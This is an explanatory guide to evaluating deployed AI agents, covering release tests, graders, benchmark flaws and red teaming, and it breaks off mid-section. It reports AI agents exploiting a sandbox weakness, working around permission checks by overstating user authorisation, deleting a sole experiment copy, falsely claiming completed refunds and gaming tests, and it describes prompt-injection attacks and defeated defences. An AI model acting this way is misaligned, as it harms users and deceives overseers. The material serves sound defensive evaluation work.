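# Continuous evaluation of deployed AI agents: release tests, staged rollouts and learning from production errors

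## What changes in a deployed agent and how a change reaches users

An AI agent consists of a language model and the code around it, and it works on a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is any function the model can invoke, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers and write software, and keep updating the agents after launch. Any update can make an agent worse, sometimes in ways its developers take weeks to notice. Continuous evaluation means checking each update before, during and after its release, and using errors from live use to improve the next version.

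Engineers call everything around the model the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which includes the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the control flow between steps and the model's settings. Any test of an agent therefore tests the two together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

A trace is the full record of one agent run. It contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the outcome. The outcome is the state of the world after the run. For a booking agent, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation, regardless of whether the agent's last message confirms the flight. When a team considers an update, the new version is called the candidate and the version currently serving users is called the incumbent.

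### What can change

- Model weights: the numbers that training sets. The team trains the model further or swaps in a new one.
- System prompt: the standing instructions that the model receives in every session.
- Tools: the functions themselves, their descriptions and their default values.
- Memory: what the harness stores between sessions, and what it keeps or cuts within one.
- Reasoning settings: how much work the model puts into a problem before it acts.
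- Serving infrastructure: the machines and software that run the model, including how many requests they process at once.
- Outside services: the databases, payment systems and other companies' interfaces behind the tools.

Changes to other parts of an agent can do as much damage as new weights. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all in the harness. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times, then reversed this a month later. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier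 steps. On April 16 the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from that line. Anthropic ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

Each change reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. The combined effect looked like a vague, uneven decline, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce it at first.

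Updating a tool can change what an identical call does. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared two versions of the tool server that lets agents work with GitHub, the code-hosting site. A call to create a repository with only a name specified produces a private repository under version 1.4.0 and a public one under version 1.3.0. Both versions accept the call as valid, so a format check passes either way. In one of their experiments, an operator did an ordinary rollback from the newer version to the older one while calls were waiting for approval, and every waiting request for a private repository became a request for a public one.

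Some changes happen without the operator doing anything. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same queries to 59 published tools over eleven weeks, holding the version numbers fixed, and the responses of seven tools changed. A test result for an agent that depends on such tools can therefore become outdated even if the team has frozen everything it controls.

Because so many parts of an agent can change, a team needs to define precisely what counts as the same agent. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes the prompts, packaged software environment, tools, permissions and approval policies in the baseline for a release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that every trace should record which version of the model, prompt, tool code and policy produced it. Without those records, a team that sees errors rise after several changes may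 have no way to tell which one to undo.

### Why pass/fail tests fall short

An ordinary software test checks whether a fixed input produces the expected output. Once it passes, it will keep passing unless somebody changes the code. These assumptions fail for agents in several ways.

An agent's output can vary between runs of the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it, and still found low consistency in outcomes across 15 models. They attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the number of requests a server handles together, so serving infrastructure can affect behaviour. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks passed at least once in five runs but only 12 of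 them passed every time, so a single run of any of the other 12 could have passed or failed by chance. Some variation is acceptable. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, observe that one request can have several equally acceptable answers, so a test that requires an exact match will reject some good answers.

Errors also compound. If a task needs N steps and the agent gets each one right with independent probability p, the chance of an error-free run is p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at p = 0.99, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. Small regressions therefore matter. Over 50 steps, a drop in per-step accuracy from 99% to 98.5% cuts the share of error-free runs from about 61% to 47%.

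In practice, an agent's steps are not independent, and agents sometimes recover from errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs, most with every step labelled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of that gap probably exists because hard tasks produce more errors at every step, not because one error causes the next. In either case, errors cluster, so checking steps in isolation will misjudge how whole runs turn out.

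An agent can also do damage on the way to a correct result. One agent in Rahman and colleagues' collection ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved because the project built. Their audit, which relied on language models to judge candidate cases, found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Side effects also make testing hazardous. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on running large online services, warns that artificial traffic sent to a billing system might cause it to charge real customers.

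The last difficulty is that an agent can fail without any visible error, whereas a conventional program often crashes or returns an error code when something goes wrong. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one request with the web's standard success code and a plausible but wrong result. Typically the database had ignored a misnamed filter and counted everything, which in the worst case inflated the count by a factor of 691.

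Agents can also fail silently by claiming success on a task they did not complete. In one simulated customer-service run examined in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), the agent confirmed a $686 refund that was not in the database. Such false claims made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This difference suggests that independent checks help, though the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

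Evidence from live systems is more limited but supports the same conclusion. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) followed a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents. The study covers only one system, run by an independent researcher, so the percentage may not apply to others.

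### An invented refund agent

The later steps use an invented example, an online shop whose agent handles 20,000 customer sessions a day. For each one, it reads the request, looks up the order, checks the refund policy and pays any refund due. The current version completes 90% of its tasks, which leaves 2,000 failed sessions a day. In most of these, the agent gives up or passes the customer to a human, which is a nuisance. But in 1 in every 2,000 sessions, or ten times a day, it sends a refund to the wrong account. This can happen without any error message, for instance when the order lookup ignores a misspelt customer field and returns somebody else's record.

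The two rates require different kinds of evidence. Suppose the candidate doubled the number of misdirected refunds, from ten a day to twenty. If nothing else changed, the completion rate would fall from 90% to 89.95%, and nobody watching that figure would notice. In a small test suite of 500 typical tasks, each run once, the incumbent would misdirect no refunds 78% of the time, and the worse candidate would misdirect none 61% of the time. A test with no misdirected refunds is therefore almost no evidence that the candidate handles refunds as safely as the incumbent.

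Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on how the agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on the other 10% may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone, as the refund agent does. In their customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

The shop's candidate combines a new model with a shortened system prompt, so if it does worse, the team will not know which change caused the decline. Google recommends small, self-contained releases because they are easier to roll back. But instructions written for an old model may not suit a new one, and Anthropic retunes Claude Code's harness before each model release. The shop can separate the effects of the two changes by testing each model with each prompt offline, then releasing only the chosen pair to live customers. Anthropic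 similarly removed lines from its system prompt to measure what each contributed, but that prompt was already in use.

### From a change to a release, and round again

The table follows the shop's candidate through one full cycle.

| Step | What the team does | Question that this step settles |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Runs the candidate on a fixed set of tasks with known right outcomes, away from customers | Does the agent still handle the tasks it handled before? |
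| Red teaming | Attacks the agent on purpose, for instance with a forged order confirmation | What can a determined person make the agent do? |
| Replay | Feeds recorded customer requests to the candidate and blocks its actions | How would it behave on the requests that customers really send? |
| Canary release | Gives the candidate a small share of live traffic for a limited time | Is it safe to go on? |
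| A/B test | Assigns customers at random to candidate or incumbent and compares the results | How much better or worse is the candidate? |
| Approval | Puts the evidence before a named person or a fixed rule | Do the gains justify the remaining risk, and who answers for the decision? |
| Error sorting | Labels failed live sessions by kind and counts them | What goes wrong in practice, and how often? |
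| Training | Turns labelled errors into examples and trains the model on them | Can the model learn to avoid the error? |

The order of release stages can vary. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes one proposal that starts with replay, followed by sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed environment), a canary, an independent review and then wider release. A shop whose agent issues refunds has good reason to require a sign-off before the canary as well, because the agent can already issue real refunds during the canary.

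For agents, it is better to keep canaries and A/B tests separate, although both split live traffic between two versions. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, advises this separation, while Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process". A canary checks for harm. It should finish in minutes or hours and end in a decision to continue or to return traffic to the incumbent, known as a rollback. An A/B test estimates the size of an effect and can need days of data. If the shop's payment calls begin to fail, the canary should reveal it quickly, but it takes an A/B test to determine whether the new model has moved completion from 90% to 91%. A candidate can therefore get through the canary without raising an alarm and still be somewhat worse than the incumbent.

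The Claude Code bug is a reason to keep all these steps, even though running them is expensive. It got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's guide uses the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which each layer has holes and the next layer catches what slips through. This works only if the holes are in different places. Many teams use the same language model to grade traces in the offline tests, in the replay and in live monitoring. If that model accepts a confident closing message as proof of a refund, the same error passes all three.

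After release, some of the sorted errors become new tasks in the offline tests. Others become training examples, and the model trained on them is a new candidate that starts again at the first row of the table.

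## Building the test suite and checking its graders

A team first tests a candidate on a suite of offline tasks. Each task has an input, a starting state and a rule for success, and a grader (code, a language model or a person) applies the rule to each run. A suite misleads the team if it lacks the tasks on which the candidate got worse, or if its graders return wrong verdicts. Wrong verdicts are harder to notice than missing tasks because the final score looks equally plausible whether or not the verdicts are correct.

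### Where tasks come from

Real failures are the best source of test tasks. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already do by hand. A small set is enough at first because early changes tend to have large effects. At the shop, each misdirected refund can become a task, with the customer's message, the misspelt field and a copy of the order database from the time of the error. But past failures can't cover problems that nobody has met or reported.

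Written rules fill part of that gap. If the shop refuses refunds after 30 days, it can write tasks for day 29 and day 31 without waiting for a mistake. Practitioners disagree about when to write tests before seeing failures. Anthropic recommends writing tests for a planned feature before the agent can perform it. *AI Evals*, a guide by two instructors who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, generally advises against this because nobody can foresee all the ways a language model will fail. It makes an exception for constraints where the team knows exactly what success looks like. Refund rules fit that exception, but tests of tone or clarity can wait until the team has read some real conversations.

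A suite also needs cases where the agent should not act. When Anthropic built tests for web search, it included questions that the model should answer from memory, because testing only questions that require a search could produce a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, if every customer in the shop's suite deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everyone would score 100%.

A model can write test requests when real ones are scarce. *AI Evals* recommends listing the ways requests differ, such as the type of issue and the customer's mood, combining these, and writing a message for each combination. Developers can use these invented requests to find failures, but not to estimate how common those failures are in real use.

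Public benchmarks are the least useful here. They can help the shop choose which models to try, but they don't include its tools or refund policy.

A task needs a clear right answer, whatever its source. Anthropic's criterion is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Anthropic also recommends storing a reference solution that passes every grader, which proves that the task is solvable. If a strong model fails a task in all 100 attempts, the task is probably broken.

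### Capability and regression suites

A capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, so its pass rate starts low and leaves room for improvements to show. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100% and any drop calls for investigation. If a team mixes the two, gains on hard tasks can hide losses on easy ones.

Anthropic moves a task from the capability suite to the regression suite once the agent passes it reliably. A team has to decide what counts as reliable. One pass is too few, and even 20 in a row are not conclusive, because an agent that succeeds at the task 90% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

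*AI Evals* suggests running tests less often, or retiring them, if everything keeps passing. That makes sense when the goal is to find things to improve, but a test that has always passed can also show when the agent gets worse. The decision should depend on how much the test costs to run and how much harm a missed failure would do. The shop can keep its code check on refund accounts indefinitely, because the check costs little to run and a failure would be serious. It might drop an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) that checks for polite greetings.

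### Running and grading a task

Every run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier runs. Runs that share resources can also fail together, for instance when a server runs out of memory, and the team may wrongly blame the candidate. The shop should restore its test database before each run and replace the payment service with a stand-in that records refunds without paying them. Otherwise the test setup should match the live one closely, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

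A grader can check the outcome, the path the agent took, or both. Anthropic generally prefers to grade the outcome, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not expect. Most benchmarks also grade the outcome. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* lists several prominent ones that give each run one score, based only on its final result. But an outcome check can miss serious damage, as with the agent that deleted an irreplaceable experiment and still passed because its project built.

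For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise is to grade the outcome and forbid a few dangerous steps. The outcome check would require exactly one refund, of the right amount, to the right account, with no other records changed. The path check would fail any run that called the payment tool before confirming that the order belonged to the customer. The agent could do everything else in any order.

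The outcome check must read the database, not a tool's message about it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) audited 34 tools that change data in four agent benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven. In a clinical benchmark, the tool for changing records returned a success message each time, although by design it changed nothing, and the grader counted that message as evidence of the change. Repeating such a test won't help, because the defect affects every run.

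People therefore need to read traces before they trust a score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Some of that 53-point gain may have come from the new harness rather than the fixes.

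*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives a useful way to sort failed runs: the agent failed, the grader rejected a good result, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient. Reviewers should also read some passing runs, because bad work that the grader accepts won't appear among the failures.

### Repeated runs and margins of error

Two measures describe how an agent performs over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that all k tries succeed. If p is the chance of success on each independent try, then:

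- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.9 and k = 8, pass@8 is almost exactly 100%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Pass@k suits a coding tool that can make several attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^k is better for the refund agent because it cannot take back a payment to the wrong person. A business customer who requests eight refunds would have a 43% chance of all eight being handled correctly.

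That figure assumes the same 90% pass rate for every task. If the agent instead always passes four fifths of the tasks and passes each of the others half the time, the average is still 90%, but pass^8 across the suite is about 80%. All the failures then come from one group of tasks that developers can examine. The team must run each task several times and calculate pass^k for each task before averaging to tell these cases apart.

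A pass rate also needs a margin of error. For n tasks and a pass rate of p, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the incumbent passes 450 of 500 tasks, the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. This formula works badly for small suites and for rates near 0% or 100%, where the Wilson interval is more accurate. Running 100 tasks five times each gives a less precise estimate than running 500 different tasks once, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

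When a failure never occurs in n tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 500 tasks, that limit is 0.6%, twelve times the incumbent's actual rate of misdirected refunds. The calculation also assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of customer requests. A suite built from past failures doesn't, so its pass rate can't be used to estimate the agent's pass rate on live requests.

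Comparing two versions on the same tasks gives a more precise answer than comparing them on different ones. Suppose the candidate passes 440 of the 500 tasks, ten fewer than the incumbent. With separate sets of tasks, the difference would be −2.0 percentage points with a margin of 3.9, which could easily be chance. With the same tasks, only those on which the versions disagree matter. If the incumbent alone passes 14 and the candidate alone passes 4, the margin shrinks to 1.7 points:

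1.96 × √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/500) / 500 ≈ 0.017

The decline is now distinguishable from chance, and the team has 18 specific tasks to review. The advantage is smaller if the agent is erratic, because two runs of the same version will then also disagree on many tasks. Running the current version twice shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

Teams should grade with code wherever they can, because it costs little to run and gives consistent results. Some failures take judgement to detect, such as a misleading explanation of the refund policy. Teams often use an LLM judge for these, but it can also make mistakes.

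Two measures of a judge's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and specificity, the share of good sessions it passes. Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for these. If 4% of sessions contain a failure, a judge that never flags anything still agrees with people 96% of the time.

To measure the two rates, *AI Evals* recommends that a domain expert label 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure. The team can put 10–20% of these in the judge's prompt as examples and use another 40–45% to refine the prompt. It should set the rest aside for a final check, because a prompt that developers have adjusted many times may work only on the examples they used to adjust it. The guide also recommends a separate judge for each failure, and Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information.

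*AI Evals* says the judge and the agent can usually use the same model if the judge agrees with human labels. This approach depends on accurate labels, so the expert must check the order record as well as the agent's closing message.

Even a good judge gives a biased count. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of sessions. Those flags include real failures and false alarms:

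flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 4%

In 1,000 sessions, the numbers are as follows.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
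|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Good session | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Of the 80 flags, 48 (60%) are false. The judge is right about 95% of good sessions, but good sessions outnumber bad ones 24 to 1. A person should therefore review flagged sessions before the team turns them into test tasks.

The corrected rate has a wide margin of error because the team has only estimated the judge's accuracy. For the shop's 1,000 sessions, with 50 labelled failures and 50 labelled good sessions, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues puts the rate at 4% plus or minus about 8 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. With 1,000 labelled good sessions instead of 50, the margin falls to about 3 points. The balanced sets that *AI Evals* recommends are good for developing a judge, but to estimate how often a rare failure occurs,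 a team should label mostly good sessions.

The correction also assumes that the judge's accuracy stays the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) made that assumption when it measured GPT-5.4 on 164 labelled pairs and applied the resulting correction to 65,704. The assumption is riskier when a team compares two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models' answers to biology and mathematics questions. The study measured each judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology, one judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using one model's calibration for both can make the better model appear worse.

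The same could happen at the shop. Suppose the candidate writes more persuasive explanations, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 while real failures rise from 4% to 5%. The judge would flag 7.75% of sessions, fewer than before. With the old correction, the estimated failure rate would be 3.7%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the candidate had improved. To avoid this, people need to label some of the candidate's own sessions before each comparison.

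### Prompt changes and partial runs

A change that looks harmless can improve results on one kind of task and worsen them on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three suites of 30 cases covered extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Simple code checks graded the answers.

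Adding generic rules to the user's prompt cut Qwen's score on document questions from 26 out of 30 to 9. The Wilson intervals for the two scores, 70–95% and 17–48%, do not overlap. But the same rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 and slightly improved both of Llama's scores. A fuller "improved" system prompt raised Qwen's total across the three suites from 50 to 65 out of 90, even though its score on document questions fell from 26 to 16. A team that looked only at the total would have released that prompt and made the document answers worse.

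The study is small. Commey wrote the prompts, tests and checks, ran each case once, and generated some cases from templates. The document checks tested for citation marks and expected terms, not whether the sources supported the answer. The results cannot show how often generic advice hurts larger models, but they justify reporting each type of task separately. The shop should report its results for the shortened system prompt this way.

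Running every task on every change can be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 287 runs from the first 28 days to design shortcuts and 287 runs from the next 24 days to test them.

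With 200 questions chosen at random, the estimated pass rate differed from the full result by 1.79 points on average. A fixed subset reduced this average error to 1.40 points. To build the subset, She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from past results, divided the questions into 200 difficulty bands and took the middle question from each. The best adaptive method, which chose each question based on the results so far, had an average error of 1.03 points. The team still deployed fixed subsets because they are simpler to run and allow question-by-question comparison. The 200-question subset was about as accurate on five other families of agents, with an average error of 1.47 points.

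Reusing old verdicts for questions whose results rarely changed worked less well. Its average error was still 1.54 points when 69% of the questions were run, compared with 0.73 for a fixed subset of similar size. It also suits regression testing poorly, because it assumes that tasks that used to pass still do.

The study covers one organisation and one benchmark, and did not measure how often a subset misses a regression or changes a release decision. Both can happen even when the subset's average is accurate. If a change breaks a single question, a subset of 200 out of 519 has about a 61% chance of leaving it out. A team can reasonably use a subset during daily work, but the subset should always include the tasks whose failure would do the most harm, and the team should run the whole regression suite before a release.

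### How well public benchmarks hold up

A respected coding benchmark can quickly lose its value. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from public projects, which experts had screened for fairness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The tests or descriptions had serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. For example, some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned.

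Answers had also leaked into training data. OpenAI probed three models from different companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even an unfair test, so a higher score may reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct work, while others covered so little that incomplete work passed. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI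 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Other agent benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that models told to find shortcuts could pass 22% of 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them.

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The usual response is to build a harder benchmark, but Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, attributes much of the problem to pass/fail scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the error in the tests. When Hu reran Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity the tests don't measure. Hu recommends partial credit, whereas *AI Evals* recommends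 pass/fail verdicts because people apply five-point scales inconsistently. Both can be right, since Hu is concerned with measurable results such as a program's speed.

Agents still have room to improve on newer benchmarks. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, which places agents in a simulated software company where requirements are scattered among 26 colleagues and sometimes conflict. In November 2026, the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests of whether a change worked but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Anyone citing such a benchmark needs to say whether they mean tests passed or assignments completed.

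Public benchmarks are still useful for shortlisting models, as long as nobody gives much weight to differences of a few points. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published score should come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which hidden requirements the tests impose and how they checked for leaks. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard.

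A private suite can leak too, if developers keep adjusting the prompt until the tasks they can see pass, or if test tasks end up in the training data. In one study of AI-built agents, systems that scored above 90 on visible examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals*. The shop should keep some tasks hidden from the people who write its prompts, and replace those tasks once the prompt writers have studied the failures. Even then, a better score does not guarantee happier customers, and the shop needs an A/B test to measure whether they are happier.

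## Red teaming the agent before release

Red teaming means attacking your own agent to find its worst failures before somebody else does. A red team searches for any input, however unusual, that leads to serious harm, whereas a benchmark estimates how the agent usually performs on a fixed set of tasks. The shop's agent could handle 499 of 500 typical requests correctly and still send money to anyone who found the right wording.

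Red-teaming results depend on who looks for weaknesses and how. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming method, points out that a test can overstate an agent's robustness if it omits one attack technique, however thoroughly it covers the others. Many teams barely test for attacks. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

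### What a red team looks for

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. In a chatbot, this produces a misleading answer, but an agent can make a payment or leak a file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the example of a flaw, since patched, in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

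Users can also misuse an agent, for instance by lying about an order or asking a coding agent for malware. Like the rest of the suite, misuse tests need both requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test with 61 malicious coding requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, each run ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. The prompts were fixed, so the test is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming, and a user who kept rephrasing a refused request might get more help.

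An agent may cause harm without any attacker by exceeding its permissions to finish its task. An outside partner testing the same Claude model saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Through its own monitoring, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A red team can test for this behaviour by giving the agent a legitimate task, blocking the permitted way to do it and leaving a forbidden way open. Replaying recorded traffic can help estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which the red team's test does not measure.

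### Planning and running the tests

The team first lists everything the agent can read, change or reveal. It then describes each serious harm as an outcome that code can check. The shop's list might begin like this.

| What the agent can reach | Possible harm | Forbidden outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Money goes to the wrong person | A refund to any account except the one that paid for the order |
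| Refund rules | A customer gets money the shop does not owe | A refund on an order more than 30 days old |
| Order database | One customer sees another's details | A reply containing details of an invented customer whose record the testers planted |
| Messages and attachments | An outsider's text controls the agent | A change to an order that belongs to somebody else |

Next, the team chooses its attackers. Staff know the prompt and tools and can start at once, but they may share the developers' blind spots. Outside experts bring techniques the staff have not seen. Public competitions attract many people of widely varying skill. An automated attacker can run overnight on every candidate. It is usually a language model that tries an attack, reads the response and tries again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recommend telling human attackers about every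 defence in the system, because a test should not depend on the attackers' ignorance.

The team should decide how much testing to do before it starts. Huo and colleagues note that no widely accepted standard exists for how much agent testing is enough, so a claim that testers found nothing means little without knowing how many attempts they made, how many hours they spent and what they knew about the system. The shop might allow 200 automated attempts at each forbidden outcome for every release candidate, and hire two outside testers for a week whenever it changes the model.

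For every successful attack, testers should save the exact input, the agent's version, the full trace and the technique, then rerun the attack several times, since it may not always work. They should also count the distinct techniques, because a hundred successes may all come from one weakness.

The fix should address the cause. If an attachment causes the agent to pay a stranger, it is better to have the payment code reject any account except the original one, whatever the model outputs, than to block that attachment's wording, which achieves little. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this approach. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary code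 that checked each response before the user saw it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, code can recognise secrets relatively easily, and a misleading explanation of the refund policy would be much harder to catch.

After a fix, the team reruns the original attack, tries variations and lets the attackers search again for attacks that work. It also reruns the ordinary regression suite, because a defence can make an agent less useful. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of a benchmark's ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with a detector called PIGuard.

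### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Each of the 41 scenarios had an agent partway through a task, such as sorting email or reviewing code. Participants wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email.

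An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final message. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the message.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and the attempt also passed a test for concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those passed the concealment test. A shop that wants to prevent wrong refunds should count every harmful action, whether or not it was concealed.

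Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers often lack this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Some attackers could still do better, because the rates average over novices and experts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

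### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose an automated method that adjusted its attacks in response to the results. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed in over 90% of cases.

One defense, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay special attention to it. On one model with this defense, the benchmark's fixed attack worked in only 1% of cases, while an automated search that used a language model to rewrite earlier attacks succeeded in 99%. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each case, which accounts for part of the difference, but half of its successes took 37 attempts or fewer.

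People and the automated search both attacked 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An automated attacker can therefore be very useful to a team with a small budget, but the team should check the successes by hand, because one of the automated attackers in the study learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

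### Attack success rates in 2026 system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. For each prompt injection test, Anthropic's September 2026 card gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows both rates for two models with reasoning switched on, without the detectors for injected instructions that Anthropic adds in its products.

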